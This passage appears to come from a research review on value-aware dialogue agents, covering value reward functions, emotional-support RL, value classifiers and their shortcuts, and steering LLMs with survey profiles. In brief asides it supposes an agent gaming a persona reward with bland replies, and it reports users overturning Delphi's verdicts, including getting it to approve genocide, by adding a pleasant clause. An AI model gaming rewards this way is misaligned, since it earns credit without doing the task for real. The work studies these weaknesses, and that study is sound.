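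Qiu and colleagues trained two text generators on it: GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 that Microsoft trained further on Reddit conversations. Each model first learned to reproduce the human replies. It then alternated between more of this supervised training and REINFORCE, a form of reinforcement learning. In a REINFORCE step, the model writes replies, a formula gives them a reward R, and the program makes those replies more likely in proportion to R (or less likely if R is negative).

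To calculate R, the value model scores every persona sentence and every generated reply on the ten values. The program normalises these lists so that the dot product of any two lies between −1 and 1, and then does the following:

1. For each reply, it calculates the dot product with every persona sentence. It keeps the highest result, r, and notes which sentence produced it.
2. It gives every persona sentence a counter, γ, that starts at 1 and goes up by 1 for each reply matched to that sentence.
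3. For each reply, it adds sign(r) · |r|^(sign(r)·γ) to a running total, using the counter of the matched sentence.
4. It divides the total by the number of persona sentences to get R.

The counter is meant to stop the model from repeating one fact about itself. Suppose two replies about skiing both match "I like to ski" at 0.8. The sentence's counter reaches 3, so each reply gets 0.8³, or 0.512. If they had matched different sentences, both counters would be 2 and each reply would get 0.8², or 0.64. The table shows what the printed formula gives for other matches, before the division in the last step.

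| Best match, r | Reward if one reply matches the sentence | Reward for each reply if two match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| −0.1 | −100 | −1,000 |
| −0.9 | −1.23 | −1.37 |

The discount only weakly discourages repetition. With a match score of 0.8, a second reply about skiing raises the total from 0.64 to 1.02, and the total keeps rising up to the fourth reply. A perfect match gets no discount, because 1 to any power is 1. If the program normalises each list to length 1, as is usual, a reply that copies a persona sentence word for word is a perfect match, so the model could repeat it indefinitely for full reward.

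The negative rows are clearly wrong. A slight mismatch of −0.1 gets a penalty of 100 points, while near-complete opposition at −0.9 gets a penalty of only 1.23. One reply that barely disagrees with the persona would cancel more than 150 replies that match different sentences at 0.8. Qiu and colleagues probably put the minus sign in the exponent to penalize repeated mismatches more than single ones. An exponent of 1/γ for negative matches would have done this with sensible penalties of 0.32 for −0.1 and 0.95 for −0.9.

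This may be only a misprint. The formula is the same in the paper's preprint, and Qiu and colleagues' project page has a dataset and a trained value model but no code for the reward. The results of the value-trained models have standard deviations of at most 0.10 across five runs, which would be surprising if rewards of −100 were common. Either the program used a different formula or negative matches were rare. Negative matches could well have been rare, since r is negative only when a reply disagrees with every sentence in the persona.

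A more basic problem is that a match may not reflect shared values. "I have four children" has little to do with most of the ten values, so its scores should be close to zero, and scaling them to length 1 mostly magnifies noise. The value model also tends to give a sentence similar scores on all ten values. If it gave "My wife does not like me anymore" −0.6 on every value and a complaint about the weather −0.2 on every value, the two would match perfectly. A persona with one cheerful and one gloomy sentence would then match almost any reply with some emotional tone.

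### Results on original and reworded personas

Qiu and colleagues used three measures. Hits@1 is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks the real reply above 19 replies from other conversations, so random guessing would score 5 per cent. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the words of the human reply. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely words. F1 measures how many words the model's reply shares with the human one.

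The first table below is for the original personas, and the second is for a reworded version of them.

| Original personas | Hits@1 (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.51 | 17.23 | 18.74 |
| GPT-2 with value reward | 16.44 | 16.83 | 18.76 |
| DialoGPT | 20.20 | 14.38 | 20.16 |
| DialoGPT with value reward | 20.97 | 13.84 | 20.22 |

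| Reworded personas | Hits@1 (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.31 | 20.64 | 18.29 |
| GPT-2 with value reward | 12.19 | 19.98 | 17.88 |
| DialoGPT | 15.80 | 17.35 | 19.08 |
| DialoGPT with value reward | 18.83 | 17.01 | 19.79 |

GPT-2's F1 fell from 18.29 to 17.88 on the reworded personas, and the gains in F1 on the original ones are negligible, although the paper describes a significant improvement on all the measures. The new record it reports for perplexity and F1 is mostly due to DialoGPT, which even without a value reward had better perplexity than the previous best system, P²Bot (14.38 against 15.12 on the original personas), and at least equalled its F1.

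The reworded personas are a better test than the originals. The workers who chatted had read the original sentences, and people tend to reuse the words in front of them even when told not to. A program given the original persona can therefore often find the right reply by looking for shared words. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues had other workers rewrite each sentence as a related trait of the same person, and warned them if they copied any significant word. For example, someone rewriting "My father worked for Ford" could mention the car industry but not Ford.

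Rewording the personas lowered Hits@1 by 4.4 points for plain DialoGPT but by only 2.1 for the value-trained version. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the model learned something from the reward beyond shared words. GPT-2 doesn't show the same pattern, since value training raised its score by about 1.9 points on both the original and the reworded personas. Rewording also leaves the topic unchanged. "I love the beach" became a sentence about a day at the seashore, and any good text encoder would give the two similar scores, even if it had learned nothing about values.

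The improvement may also come partly from extra supervised training. The value-trained models received more of it between the reinforcement steps, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the comparison models had as much. Supervised training minimises perplexity directly, so more of it should improve perplexity. A fair control would run the same schedule with a random reward, or with a reward for plain sentence similarity, but Qiu and colleagues report neither.

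Even a large, well-controlled gain on these measures would be little evidence that the replies fit the persona's values. If the human reply is "I quit my job to travel", the reply "I would never quit my job to travel" expresses nearly the opposite priorities, but it contains all six of the same words and gets an F1 of 0.86. "Seeing new countries matters more than money" expresses much the same priorities and gets 0. Perplexity also rewards the exact words that one person happened to choose. Hits@1 compares the real reply with replies from other conversations, most of which are wrong because they don't fit what the other speaker just said. The paper reports no test in which people judged whether the replies suited the persona's values.

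### Value scores and emotions

The second experiment used EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 25,000 conversations about emotional situations. Each situation has one of 32 emotion labels, such as "proud" for a promotion. Qiu and colleagues used BERT to turn a description of the situation into a vector, h, and added the value model's ten scores, v, to the end of it. A final layer then calculated a probability for each emotion:

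e = softmax(W[h; v] + b)

W and b are weights that the program learns, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The ten additional numbers raised BERT's accuracy from 42.93 to 45.67 per cent, and that of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 41.81 to 43.98 per cent. These gains are several times larger than the reported margins of 0.1 to 0.3 points, so they are probably real.

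Values could plausibly help here because people feel proud when they achieve something they care about, so a high achievement score suggests pride. But general sentiment could produce the same gain. Emotions such as pride and shame differ in whether the situation is good or bad for the person, and the value model predicts this difference better than it distinguishes one value from another. If all ten scores rise and fall together, they in effect give W one additional number, a measure of how pleasant the situation sounds.

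The value model also adds information from ValueNet's labelled sentences, which BERT alone did not have. Two simple checks would have been to replace the ten value scores with an ordinary sentiment score, or with the average of the ten. If accuracy had stayed at 45.67 with the average, the differences between the values would have contributed nothing.

Qiu and colleagues then used the predicted emotions to improve replies by putting the most likely emotion word in front of the text, as in "proud I finally got promoted!" For DialoGPT, emotion words from a classifier without value scores lowered perplexity from 13.48 to 12.32, and those from the classifier with value scores lowered it to 12.12. The value scores account for 0.20 of the total improvement of 1.36. They affect the generator only through the single emotion word, which doesn't identify the values involved.

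### Later rewards for specific values

In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) argued that ValueNet and similar datasets are a poor basis for judging language models because they contain only human utterances. They labelled 5,000 language-model answers to provocative questions according to the ten Schwartz values. GPT-4 did most of the labelling, and people with psychology degrees handled the doubtful cases. They proposed using a model trained on these labels as a reward model, and aligning a chatbot by reducing the distance between its values and a target list, which would bring back the weaknesses of the distance rule.

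The reward in Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, depends on what the user says next. Their system, ES-VR, talks to people in distress and tries to strengthen values that might help them. At each turn, a detector trained on Reddit conversations picks up to three target values. The reward for a reply at turn t is

R = Σ γ^(k−1) · N(t+k), for k = 1 to h

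where N(t+k) counts how often the target values appear in the user's message k turns later, h is the number of turns to look ahead, and γ is here a discount for later turns. Kim and colleagues got the best results with h = 3 and γ = 1, which means no discount. Suppose the target values appear twice, once and once in the three messages after one reply, and only once in total after another. The rewards are 4 and 1. The difference exceeds their threshold of 2, so the pair becomes a training example that teaches the model to prefer the first reply.

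The design is attractive because an agent can't earn this reward just by using value words itself. But GPT-4o-mini simulated the users during training, so the agent learned what makes another language model talk about values.

Kim and colleagues chose values over emotions because a sentiment classifier can give a high score to a message that is merely polite. A polite "Thank you" scored 0.758 for positivity, while a message in which the user committed to a difficult change scored only 0.583. They also trained a version of ES-VR with a reward for positive emotion instead, a kind of control that the 2022 experiments lacked. GPT-4o-mini compared the two systems on how well conversations brought out and strengthened the user's values. The emotion-reward version won 49 per cent of the comparisons from the user's side and 51 per cent from the supporter's, so on this test the value reward brought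 out values no better than the emotion reward.

The judge favoured a system that wrote 73 words per turn, about three times as many as most others, and the therapists on the team thought it overrated that system. ES-VR also did somewhat better than untrained models at its specific goal. Its target values appeared in the user's next relevant message 72 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for GPT-4o-mini with the same targets and suggested replies. Kim and colleagues didn't report this figure for the emotion-trained twin, which would have been the most informative comparison.

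A newer paper, *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tested several training methods on one simulated population of users and found similar results.

| Method | What the reward measures | Cognitive growth | Emotional improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 56.69 | 61.12 |
| ES-VR | The user's values | 59.09 | 62.15 |
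| RLVER | The user's emotions | 59.81 | 73.95 |
| NeMo | Both growth and emotion | 69.31 | 88.86 |

The emotion reward matched the value reward even on cognitive growth, which Bo and colleagues consider the purpose of ES-VR. Growth in their sense isn't the same as expressing particular values, so this is indirect evidence against value rewards. They also trained NeMo, their own method, on the simulator they used for the test, which gave it an advantage.

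NeMo changes its weights from turn to turn. It gives emotion more weight when the user is very upset, because they mostly need comfort then, and gives guidance more weight once they are calmer. When a reply helps one goal and harms the other, NeMo weights the two equally. This is meant to keep the gain from making up for the harm, but a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 0.2 still average to a reward of +0.2. An agent with a value profile would have the same problem whenever a reply served one value at another's expense.

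### Language models as judges of a persona

Researchers have also rewarded agents for fitting a persona without calculating value scores. An earlier method learned from a small set of contradictions that people had labelled, but a language model can judge consistency instead. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge whether each line of dialogue was consistent with the persona. Training a smaller model on these judgements raised its consistency by 58.5 per cent in open-ended conversation. On this task, the Llama model agreed with human raters 75 per cent of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (71 per cent).

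Such a judge can detect that "I would never quit my job to travel" contradicts an adventurous persona, which a comparison of ten noisy scores may well miss. But a bland reply such as "That sounds nice" contradicts nothing, so an agent could presumably score well by saying little about itself. Abdulhai and colleagues also warn that the reward may penalise a character for changing its mind for good reason.

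Consistency with a persona covers more than values. *SocialRL* (2026) uses a language model to write a checklist for each turn of a conversation, and one of the checklist's six headings is whether the reply fits the character's profile, identity, values and speaking style. An agent trained on such a checklist might improve its score by matching the character's speaking style, without reflecting the character's values any better.

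This worry is realistic because reward models tend to favour style. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six reward models a user's profile and two replies, one that fitted the user's values and one in the user's preferred style. Without instructions on which mattered more, all six chose the reply in the preferred style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The profiles contained about 200 statements on values and only four on style, but the preference for style persisted when the researchers cut the value statements to four.

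The best models picked the right reply less than 75 per cent of the time with the full profile, and over 99 per cent of the time when they saw only the relevant preferences. The second figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly under that condition. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the few relevant statements in a long profile. An agent trained on such a reward model would also learn that model's preference for style.

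Judging one reply at a time can also miss changes later in a conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered assistants towards one of two opposing Schwartz values for ten turns, using prompts or changes to the model's internal activity, while a simulated user pushed for the same value or the opposite one. To track the assistant's values, they trained a simple classifier on its internal activity, with labels from ValueNet and two other datasets. When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the assistant usually favoured the value it had originally leaned towards, and steering that seemed to work in the first few turns often faded or reversed by the end. They didn't train the assistants with a reward, and an agent trained that way might keep its target value for longer. A test like PERSONA-CHAT's couldn't show whether it did, because each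 reply it scores follows a human-written conversation.

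## Tests of whether value models read values or wording

Training pushes a classifier to match the labels, whether it does so from the values expressed or only from the wording. Suppose that 80 per cent of the training sentences containing the word "rules" describe someone breaking them. A model that predicts −1 for conformity whenever a sentence contains "rules" will be right on 80 per cent of those sentences, even if it can't tell obedience from disobedience. Researchers usually create the test set by splitting one collection at random, so the same pattern appears in both parts and the test doesn't reveal the problem.

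This is called shortcut learning, where a model relies on a surface cue that predicts the label in one dataset but may not do so elsewhere. ValueNet is an obvious place to suspect it, because its examples were selected by keyword search and BERT only narrowly outperformed fastText. The order of the options or the way a user describes a quarrel can also sway a language model, and a discount badge can sway an agent that shops online. To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to change the cue and the value separately and see which change affects the score.

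### Five checks

| Check | Example item | Result that favours value tracking | Result that suggests a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword without the keywords | "I obeyed the king's order" becomes "The king told me to go, so I went" | The conformity score barely moves | The score drops towards 0 |
| Reverse the value but keep the words | "I hid the sceptre from the thief for the king" becomes "I hid the sceptre from the king for the thief" | The conformity score changes sign | The score stays the same |
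| Test a topic absent from training | After training without any sentences about food, score "She bakes the New Year loaf exactly as her great-grandmother did" for tradition | Accuracy is close to that on familiar topics | Accuracy falls to that of always giving the commonest label |
| Withhold part of the input | Score "I forgot how to be happy" without naming a value | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy hardly changes |
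| Swap the persona but keep the candidates | The servant can fetch the sceptre or slip away, and "I do what I am told" becomes "I hate being told what to do" | The choice changes from fetching to slipping away | The choice stays the same |

The first two checks should be used together, because a program that returns 0.3 for every sentence passes the rewording check perfectly, and one that changes its answer at the slightest edit will often pass the reversal check. A model does well only if its answer stays the same after the rewording and changes after the reversal. Language models' answers also vary from one run to the next, so researchers need to measure how often the answer changes when they ask exactly the same question twice.

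Reversing a statement's meaning should change the direction of its value score without making the value irrelevant. The annotation guide in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) gives the example "I never went to church", which is still relevant to tradition although it contradicts it. If adding "never" lowers a model's tradition score from 0.8 to 0, the model is wrong, because a score of 0 means the value is irrelevant.

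Hiding the value's name from the model would be a weak test on ValueNet as it stands, because the keyword in each sentence largely reveals which value the question is about. The test needs sentences that people have labelled for several values, where the same sentence gets different labels for different values.

A model could pass the persona swap by matching words, unless the two personas share most of their words, like "I always obey the king" and "I only pretend to obey the king". The model's choice may also stay the same for a good reason, since even a rebellious servant might fetch the sceptre to avoid being hanged. Human readers should therefore first confirm that they would choose a different candidate for each persona.

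### ETHICS and Delphi

*Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and colleagues, describes ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples and an early attempt to remove shortcuts from a test. In its commonsense morality section, a model reads what a narrator did and decides whether it was clearly wrong. RoBERTa got about 90 per cent right on the ordinary test set but only 63 per cent on a harder one, where guessing would get about 50. The same model later served as an artificial conscience in the Infocom games.

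Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built the harder set by adversarial filtering. They ran small language models on the candidate examples and kept the ones these models found hardest. This tends to remove examples whose answer can be guessed from a single word, because the small models usually get those right. But the filter also keeps examples that are legitimately difficult or mislabelled. And because the small models were compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, it selects examples that are also hard for the full-size models. The 27-point fall therefore probably overstates how much of RoBERTa's original score came from shortcuts, but it does show that 90 per cent was a poor guide to the model's accuracy on harder examples.

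In October 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, the moral model behind the GALAD agent, with a website where anyone could type in an act and receive a verdict. Human judges accepted about 92 per cent of its answers on the researchers' own test examples, but visitors to the site soon found that small additions could overturn its verdicts. For example, it would approve of genocide if the question added that this would make everybody happy. A pleasant clause often does make an everyday act more acceptable, so a model trained on everyday acts could easily have learned to give such clauses weight regardless of the act.

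Zeerak Talat and colleagues made a broader criticism in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), arguing that crowdworkers' pooled opinions record what some people think, and that presenting them as moral verdicts gives them an authority they lack. Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype for describing people's judgements, not a source of advice, and that somebody has to study how to teach language models human norms because the models already produce morally loaded text. This is a fair answer to the criticism about authority, but it doesn't excuse the genocide verdict, because hardly anyone Delphi was supposed to describe would have agreed with it.

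### New topics and new kinds of text

In 2022, Kiesel and colleagues used the topic check on their collection of arguments. Their taxonomy combines four lists of values from social science surveys. Each of its 54 values is worded as something good to be or have, such as "be creative" or "have good health". The values are grouped into 20 categories, which are the 19 refined Schwartz values plus objectivity. The researchers trained BERT on 60 of the 71 debate topics in the American arguments and tested it on seven others.

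BERT's average F1 over the 20 categories was 0.34, against 0.28 for a program that answers yes to every category. Over the 54 individual values, it was 0.25 against 0.16. These leads are small, but without a score for familiar topics, we can't tell how much the unfamiliar ones lowered BERT's scores. BERT was best at detecting the value of good health, with an F1 of 0.81, perhaps because it is hard to argue about health without medical words.

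The same model did no worse on small sets of arguments from African, Chinese and Indian sources, with scores of 0.38, 0.37 and 0.41 for the categories. However, all the annotators lived in the United States, so the test measures how well the model matches US residents' readings of these arguments.

These arguments became the basis of the 2023 contest ValueEval, which enlarged the set to 9,324. The winning system reached an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.42 for a BERT baseline. For the 2024 contest, the organisers switched from short arguments to news articles and political manifestos. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes the new data as 2,648 texts in nine languages, annotated by more than 70 value scholars. For each of 74,231 sentences, a program had to identify which of the 19 refined values the sentence refers to, if any. In a second task, it had to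 determine whether the sentence attains or constrains each of those values.

The annotators had instructions not to go by keywords. According to the contest's web page, Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024*, words such as "budgets" or "costs" count as a reference to power over resources only if money is an important part of the reasoning.

The table gives F1 scores for the first task, overall and for four of the values.

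| System | All 19 values | Universalism: nature | Conformity: rules | Self-direction: thought | Humility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o without training examples | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| BERT baseline | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Winner of 2023, not retrained | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Random answers | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

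The fourth row is the most informative about shortcuts. In 2023 this system beat BERT by 14 points when both had trained on the same arguments. On news and manifestos, it scored four points below a BERT trained on the new texts. Its score fell from 0.56 to 0.20 partly because the new data is harder, with about half the sentences referring to no value, but that doesn't explain why it lost to a weaker model. Much of what it had learned was evidently about how people express values in short arguments. The organisers conclude that value detectors are not yet robust across genres.

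Some systems scored zero on humility for a different reason. Only 0.2 per cent of the sentences refer to it, so the trained systems had few examples to learn from, and one team left it out altogether. GPT-4o, which needed no examples, did best on it.

The contest offers less evidence about transfer between languages, because all nine languages were in the training data. The two best teams worked with the original languages while most others used English translations, but those two teams also used large models or combinations of models, which may also explain their results. The labels vary a good deal between languages. The annotators found a value in 86 per cent of the Hebrew sentences but only 30 per cent of the French ones, and their agreement ranged from 0.37 for German to 0.70 for Greek on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Some of this variation must reflect the choice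 of texts, but the annotators for different languages may also have applied the guide differently.

In the second task, the best F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.81 for BERT and 0.52 for random answers. A program that is given the value at stake can usually classify the sentence as for or against it. ValueNet's model had the same strength and weakness.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested newer systems on the contest's English data. A trained DeBERTa model, a successor to BERT, scored 0.31, while the best of three large language models given no training examples scored 0.24. In both cases, the program added to each input the two most relevant passages from a small library of definitions and advice on telling similar values apart.

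To see why this helped, Yeste and Rosso replaced the relevant passages with random ones from the same library. The scores below are for models that read the whole document.

| Model | No passages | Random passages | Relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the task | 0.285 | 0.311 | 0.314 |
| Gemma 3 12B, not trained on it | 0.181 | 0.182 | 0.202 |

DeBERTa gained nearly as much from irrelevant passages about values as from relevant ones, while Gemma improved only when the passages suited the sentence. Without the random condition, the two gains would have looked alike, and readers might have credited both to a better understanding of the sentence.

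The passages also caused errors that Yeste and Rosso describe as mistaking topical relevance for the expression of a value. In one article, a commissioner concedes that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better, which the annotators labelled as conformity to rules. DeBERTa labelled this correctly without a passage, but when a passage on societal security was added to its input, it predicted that value too. An agent making this mistake would treat a remark about burglary as a sign that the speaker cares about security.

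### Rewording, framing and option order

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tested both rewording and reversal in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. They wrote 50 medical dilemmas in which two reasonable recommendations serve different values, such as respecting a patient's wishes and preventing harm, and gave the dilemmas to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To test the effect of wording, they separated the phrases that carry the values from the rest of the case and paraphrased one phrase at a time, changing between 20 and 100 per cent of its words. As a control, they reversed the phrase's meaning, for instance by changing a patient's preference from treatment A to treatment B.

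The models departed from their usual decision about 3 per cent of the time with the original wording. With paraphrases, the average stayed below 9 per cent however many words changed, and a rank-based test found no reliable difference from the original. Reversals changed decisions far more often. A model that responds to the values in the case should behave this way, and these results are much better evidence of that than a high accuracy score.

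Some individual cases may still depend on wording. If most paraphrases have no effect and a few have a large one, the average can rise without a rank test detecting a difference. A reversal can also be a crude change of fact, so a model that always did what the patient asked would respond correctly to many of the reversals without weighing autonomy against anything else.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports similar stability for choices between protecting a living being and protecting an object. Across 262 matched prompts, paraphrasing did not reliably shift the choices of any of four models. The paraphrases had to keep every physical detail and the order of the options, and two judges had to approve each one. This filtering makes the comparison fair but excludes the looser rewording that users produce.

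Questionnaire results have proved less stable. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on the Political Compass, a survey that places people on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10. Rewording the statements moved the economic scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points in English. It also almost entirely removed an apparent effect of language on GPT-3.5, whose economic score had shifted by 2.1 points between languages with the official wording.

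The contrast may arise because a survey item is a single statement, so a loaded phrase directly affects whether the model agrees with it. In a dilemma, the model sees two options and the facts of the case, so one phrase may matter less. But the studies also used different models, so the format may not be the cause.

Context can affect a model's preferences more than wording does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' preferences between countries under different deployment contexts, the settings in which a model is supposed to be working. Changing the context produced a significant shift in 37 per cent of the comparisons, compared with only 10 per cent for changing the wording. A shift with context isn't necessarily a fault, since different values can legitimately matter in different settings, but a value score measured in one setting may not hold in another.

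Stability under one kind of change doesn't guarantee stability under others. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards it gave to its own moral arguments. Before this training, reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of highly ambiguous scenarios, and afterwards in 6.6 per cent. But the trained model also accepted the user's framing of a situation more often, in 7.5 per cent of cases instead of 5.2, so checking only option order would give a misleading impression that its moral judgement had improved. A larger model judging the same answers found that acceptance of the user's framing rose by 4.3 points.

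For an agent with a value profile, framing is probably a more serious problem than option order. A designer can cancel the effect of order by presenting the options both ways and averaging the scores, but there is no such simple remedy when a user describes reading a partner's messages as "making sure we're honest with each other".

### Disagreement between readers

A low score can also mean that people read the text differently. Suppose that 60 per cent of readers think a sentence serves benevolence and 40 per cent think it doesn't. A model can match a randomly chosen reader at most 60 per cent of the time, by always giving the majority's answer. Two randomly chosen readers match each other only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that has learned only the majority view will therefore agree with individual people more often than they agree with one another.

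In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly 5,211 social media posts express each of the 19 refined Schwartz values. They measured how similarly two raters ranked the values in the same post.

| Comparison with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without training examples | 0.17 |
| Another person | 0.20 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.26 |
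| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.29 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.33 |

The absolute correlations make the raters seem to disagree more than they did. Most ratings are 0, so if two people each see one value in a post and pick different ones, their correlation is slightly negative although they agree on the other 17. The raters still clearly differed, and not only through carelessness. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and personal security, how much people cared about the value helped predict how much of it they saw in a post. The adjustment in the last row uses each person's answers to 25 extra questions about how strongly particular posts express particular values.

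This makes it harder to separate a person's priorities from what a text means for a value. An agent that scores every candidate with one shared value model relies on the assumption that its user reads sentences as the average annotator does. For some users and values, that assumption will be wrong even if the model uses no shortcuts.

The raw agreement figures don't rule out shortcuts either. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compares a language model's labels with the average human rating on 4,562 of these posts. On a scale from 0 to 6, the model was off by 0.95 points on average and a single person by 1.07. Interpreting these errors requires a comparison with a program that ignores the post and always gives the value's average rating. That program's error could be fairly low too, because most posts score 0 on most values.

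How much annotators disagree also depends on the task. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators agreed well on which Schwartz values a text contained (a kappa of 0.75) and even better when they also had to say whether the text was for or against each one (0.81). A judge made from two versions of GPT-4.1 reached a kappa of only about 0.62 with human annotators, so human disagreement can't explain most of its shortfall.

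The physicians who labelled the dilemmas for Chandak and colleagues agreed on 59 per cent of their labels. In 83 per cent of the disagreements, one physician thought a recommendation affected a value and another thought it was neutral. They seldom disagreed about whether the effect was good or bad. The Touché systems also had difficulty deciding whether a value was at stake, so this seems to be the hard part for both people and programs.

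Looking at texts on which people agree can help separate disagreement from error. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked language models to name the main Schwartz value in 1,000 short Russian texts. Two people labelled each text and chose the same value 62 per cent of the time. Across 20 models, the first answer matched the reference label 68 per cent of the time, and one of the top three answers matched it 89 per cent.

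The models labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9 per cent of the benevolence texts as universalism. Chetvergov and colleagues examined 62 texts that at least half the models had misread in the same way. They concluded that the errors mostly concerned meaning, such as who benefits from an act or why someone obeys a rule, rather than isolated words. In the universalism cases, for example, the models reduced a demand for everyone's welfare to kindness towards particular people. However, pleasant details led the models to label nine texts about novelty as hedonism, which is closer to a response to surface cues. The prompt also gave the values' names without definitions, and the meaning of "universalism" is not obvious from its name.

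Both people independently chose the reference label for 611 of the texts. The models' accuracy on these was 71 per cent, which implies about 65 per cent on the rest. Human disagreement therefore accounts for only a small part of the models' errors.

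## Steering language models with people's survey profiles

The agent in LIGHT gets its priorities from the value model's scores for a persona, and the model can wrongly score an unhappy character as disliking every value. A completed questionnaire avoids this problem because it contains a real person's own ratings. Researchers have given language models such ratings to predict what the respondents think about other subjects and to write advice that suits them. The predictions are much easier to check because they can be compared with the respondents' actual answers.

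### Predicting people's other answers

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, sorted 54,763 respondents to the European Social Survey into 100 groups with similar PVQ answers, and added the average profiles of 28 countries. For each of these 128 profiles, they trained a copy of LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on arguments from the ValueEval contest. Each copy learned to make an argument only if its profile scored at least 3 out of 6 for every value behind the argument. It also learned to rate arguments as more or less "like me", in the style of the PVQ.

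The trained copies then answered the survey's questions about trust, well-being, politics and democracy. With all answers rescaled to between 0 and 1, their mean squared error was 0.099, compared with 0.137 for the untrained model with the profile in its prompt. That is a clear improvement, but the answers were still typically off by about 0.31. If the groups' average answers all lay between 0.2 and 0.8, a program that always answered 0.5 would have a mean squared error of at most 0.09.

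Kang and colleagues also describe a test of behaviour, but it used no records of what people did. Instead, they assumed that a group scoring 4 for a value on the six-point scale, or 0.6 after rescaling, would follow that value in 60 per cent of a set of ValueNet situations. Training barely reduced the error on this test, from 0.073 to 0.071.

Group averages also hide the differences between individuals, which matter most to an agent with one user. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 31 facts about each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, including all 21 PVQ answers, and asked for that person's answers to 15 attitude questions. The models' answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with the person's own, but 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with the same attributes, estimated from the survey.

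Much of the shortfall is unavoidable because the 31 facts explain only about 19 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Even the typical answer therefore correlates only 0.44 (the square root of 0.19) with an individual's answer. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.44 gives 0.26, close to Gemini's 0.28, so Gemini's limited success with individuals seems to come almost entirely from predicting what similar people tend to say.

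Both models also rely too heavily on the profile, which accounts for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in their answers as in people's. The fact closest in meaning to the question tends to dominate. For a question about climate change, this would presumably be the respondent's rating of caring for nature. It is sensible to use that rating, but people who care about nature differ in how much they worry about the climate, and the models' answers reflect little of this variation. When Suchecki and Florès removed the dominant fact, the second most influential one became dominant in 13 of the 15 questions. Their prompt always put the value ratings directly before the question, which may have given the ratings extra weight.

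Training on survey answers doesn't solve the problem. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained models on the World Values Survey, using a description of about 60 words for each respondent. The best model gave the respondent's exact answer 57.9 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common answer to each question would score 52.6 per cent, and always giving the most common answer in the respondent's country would score 63.2 per cent. The country figure is slightly inflated because the most common answers are taken from the test data, but it suggests that a respondent's country alone predicts their answers better than the model did using the description.

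Ziaei's main concern is that the trained model's answers vary too little, with half the standard deviation of people's answers overall and 11 per cent of it for Nigeria. Predictions should vary less than real answers. If a profile explains 19 per cent of the variation, as in the European data, the best possible predictions have a standard deviation 0.44 times that of the real answers. The figure for Nigeria is far below that, so the model must have given most Nigerians nearly the same answer regardless of their profiles. For the rich Western countries in the sample, its answers had 70 to 87 per cent of the real spread.

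Survey training can also affect a model's judgements outside surveys. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained three small models to give the lowest rating to statements expressing one value while keeping their usual ratings for the other nine. They also trained a control model on the same statements with the ratings unchanged. The models then judged quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. For instance, a model trained to give security the lowest rating should be more likely to blame someone who protects their own finances by refusing a friend a large loan.

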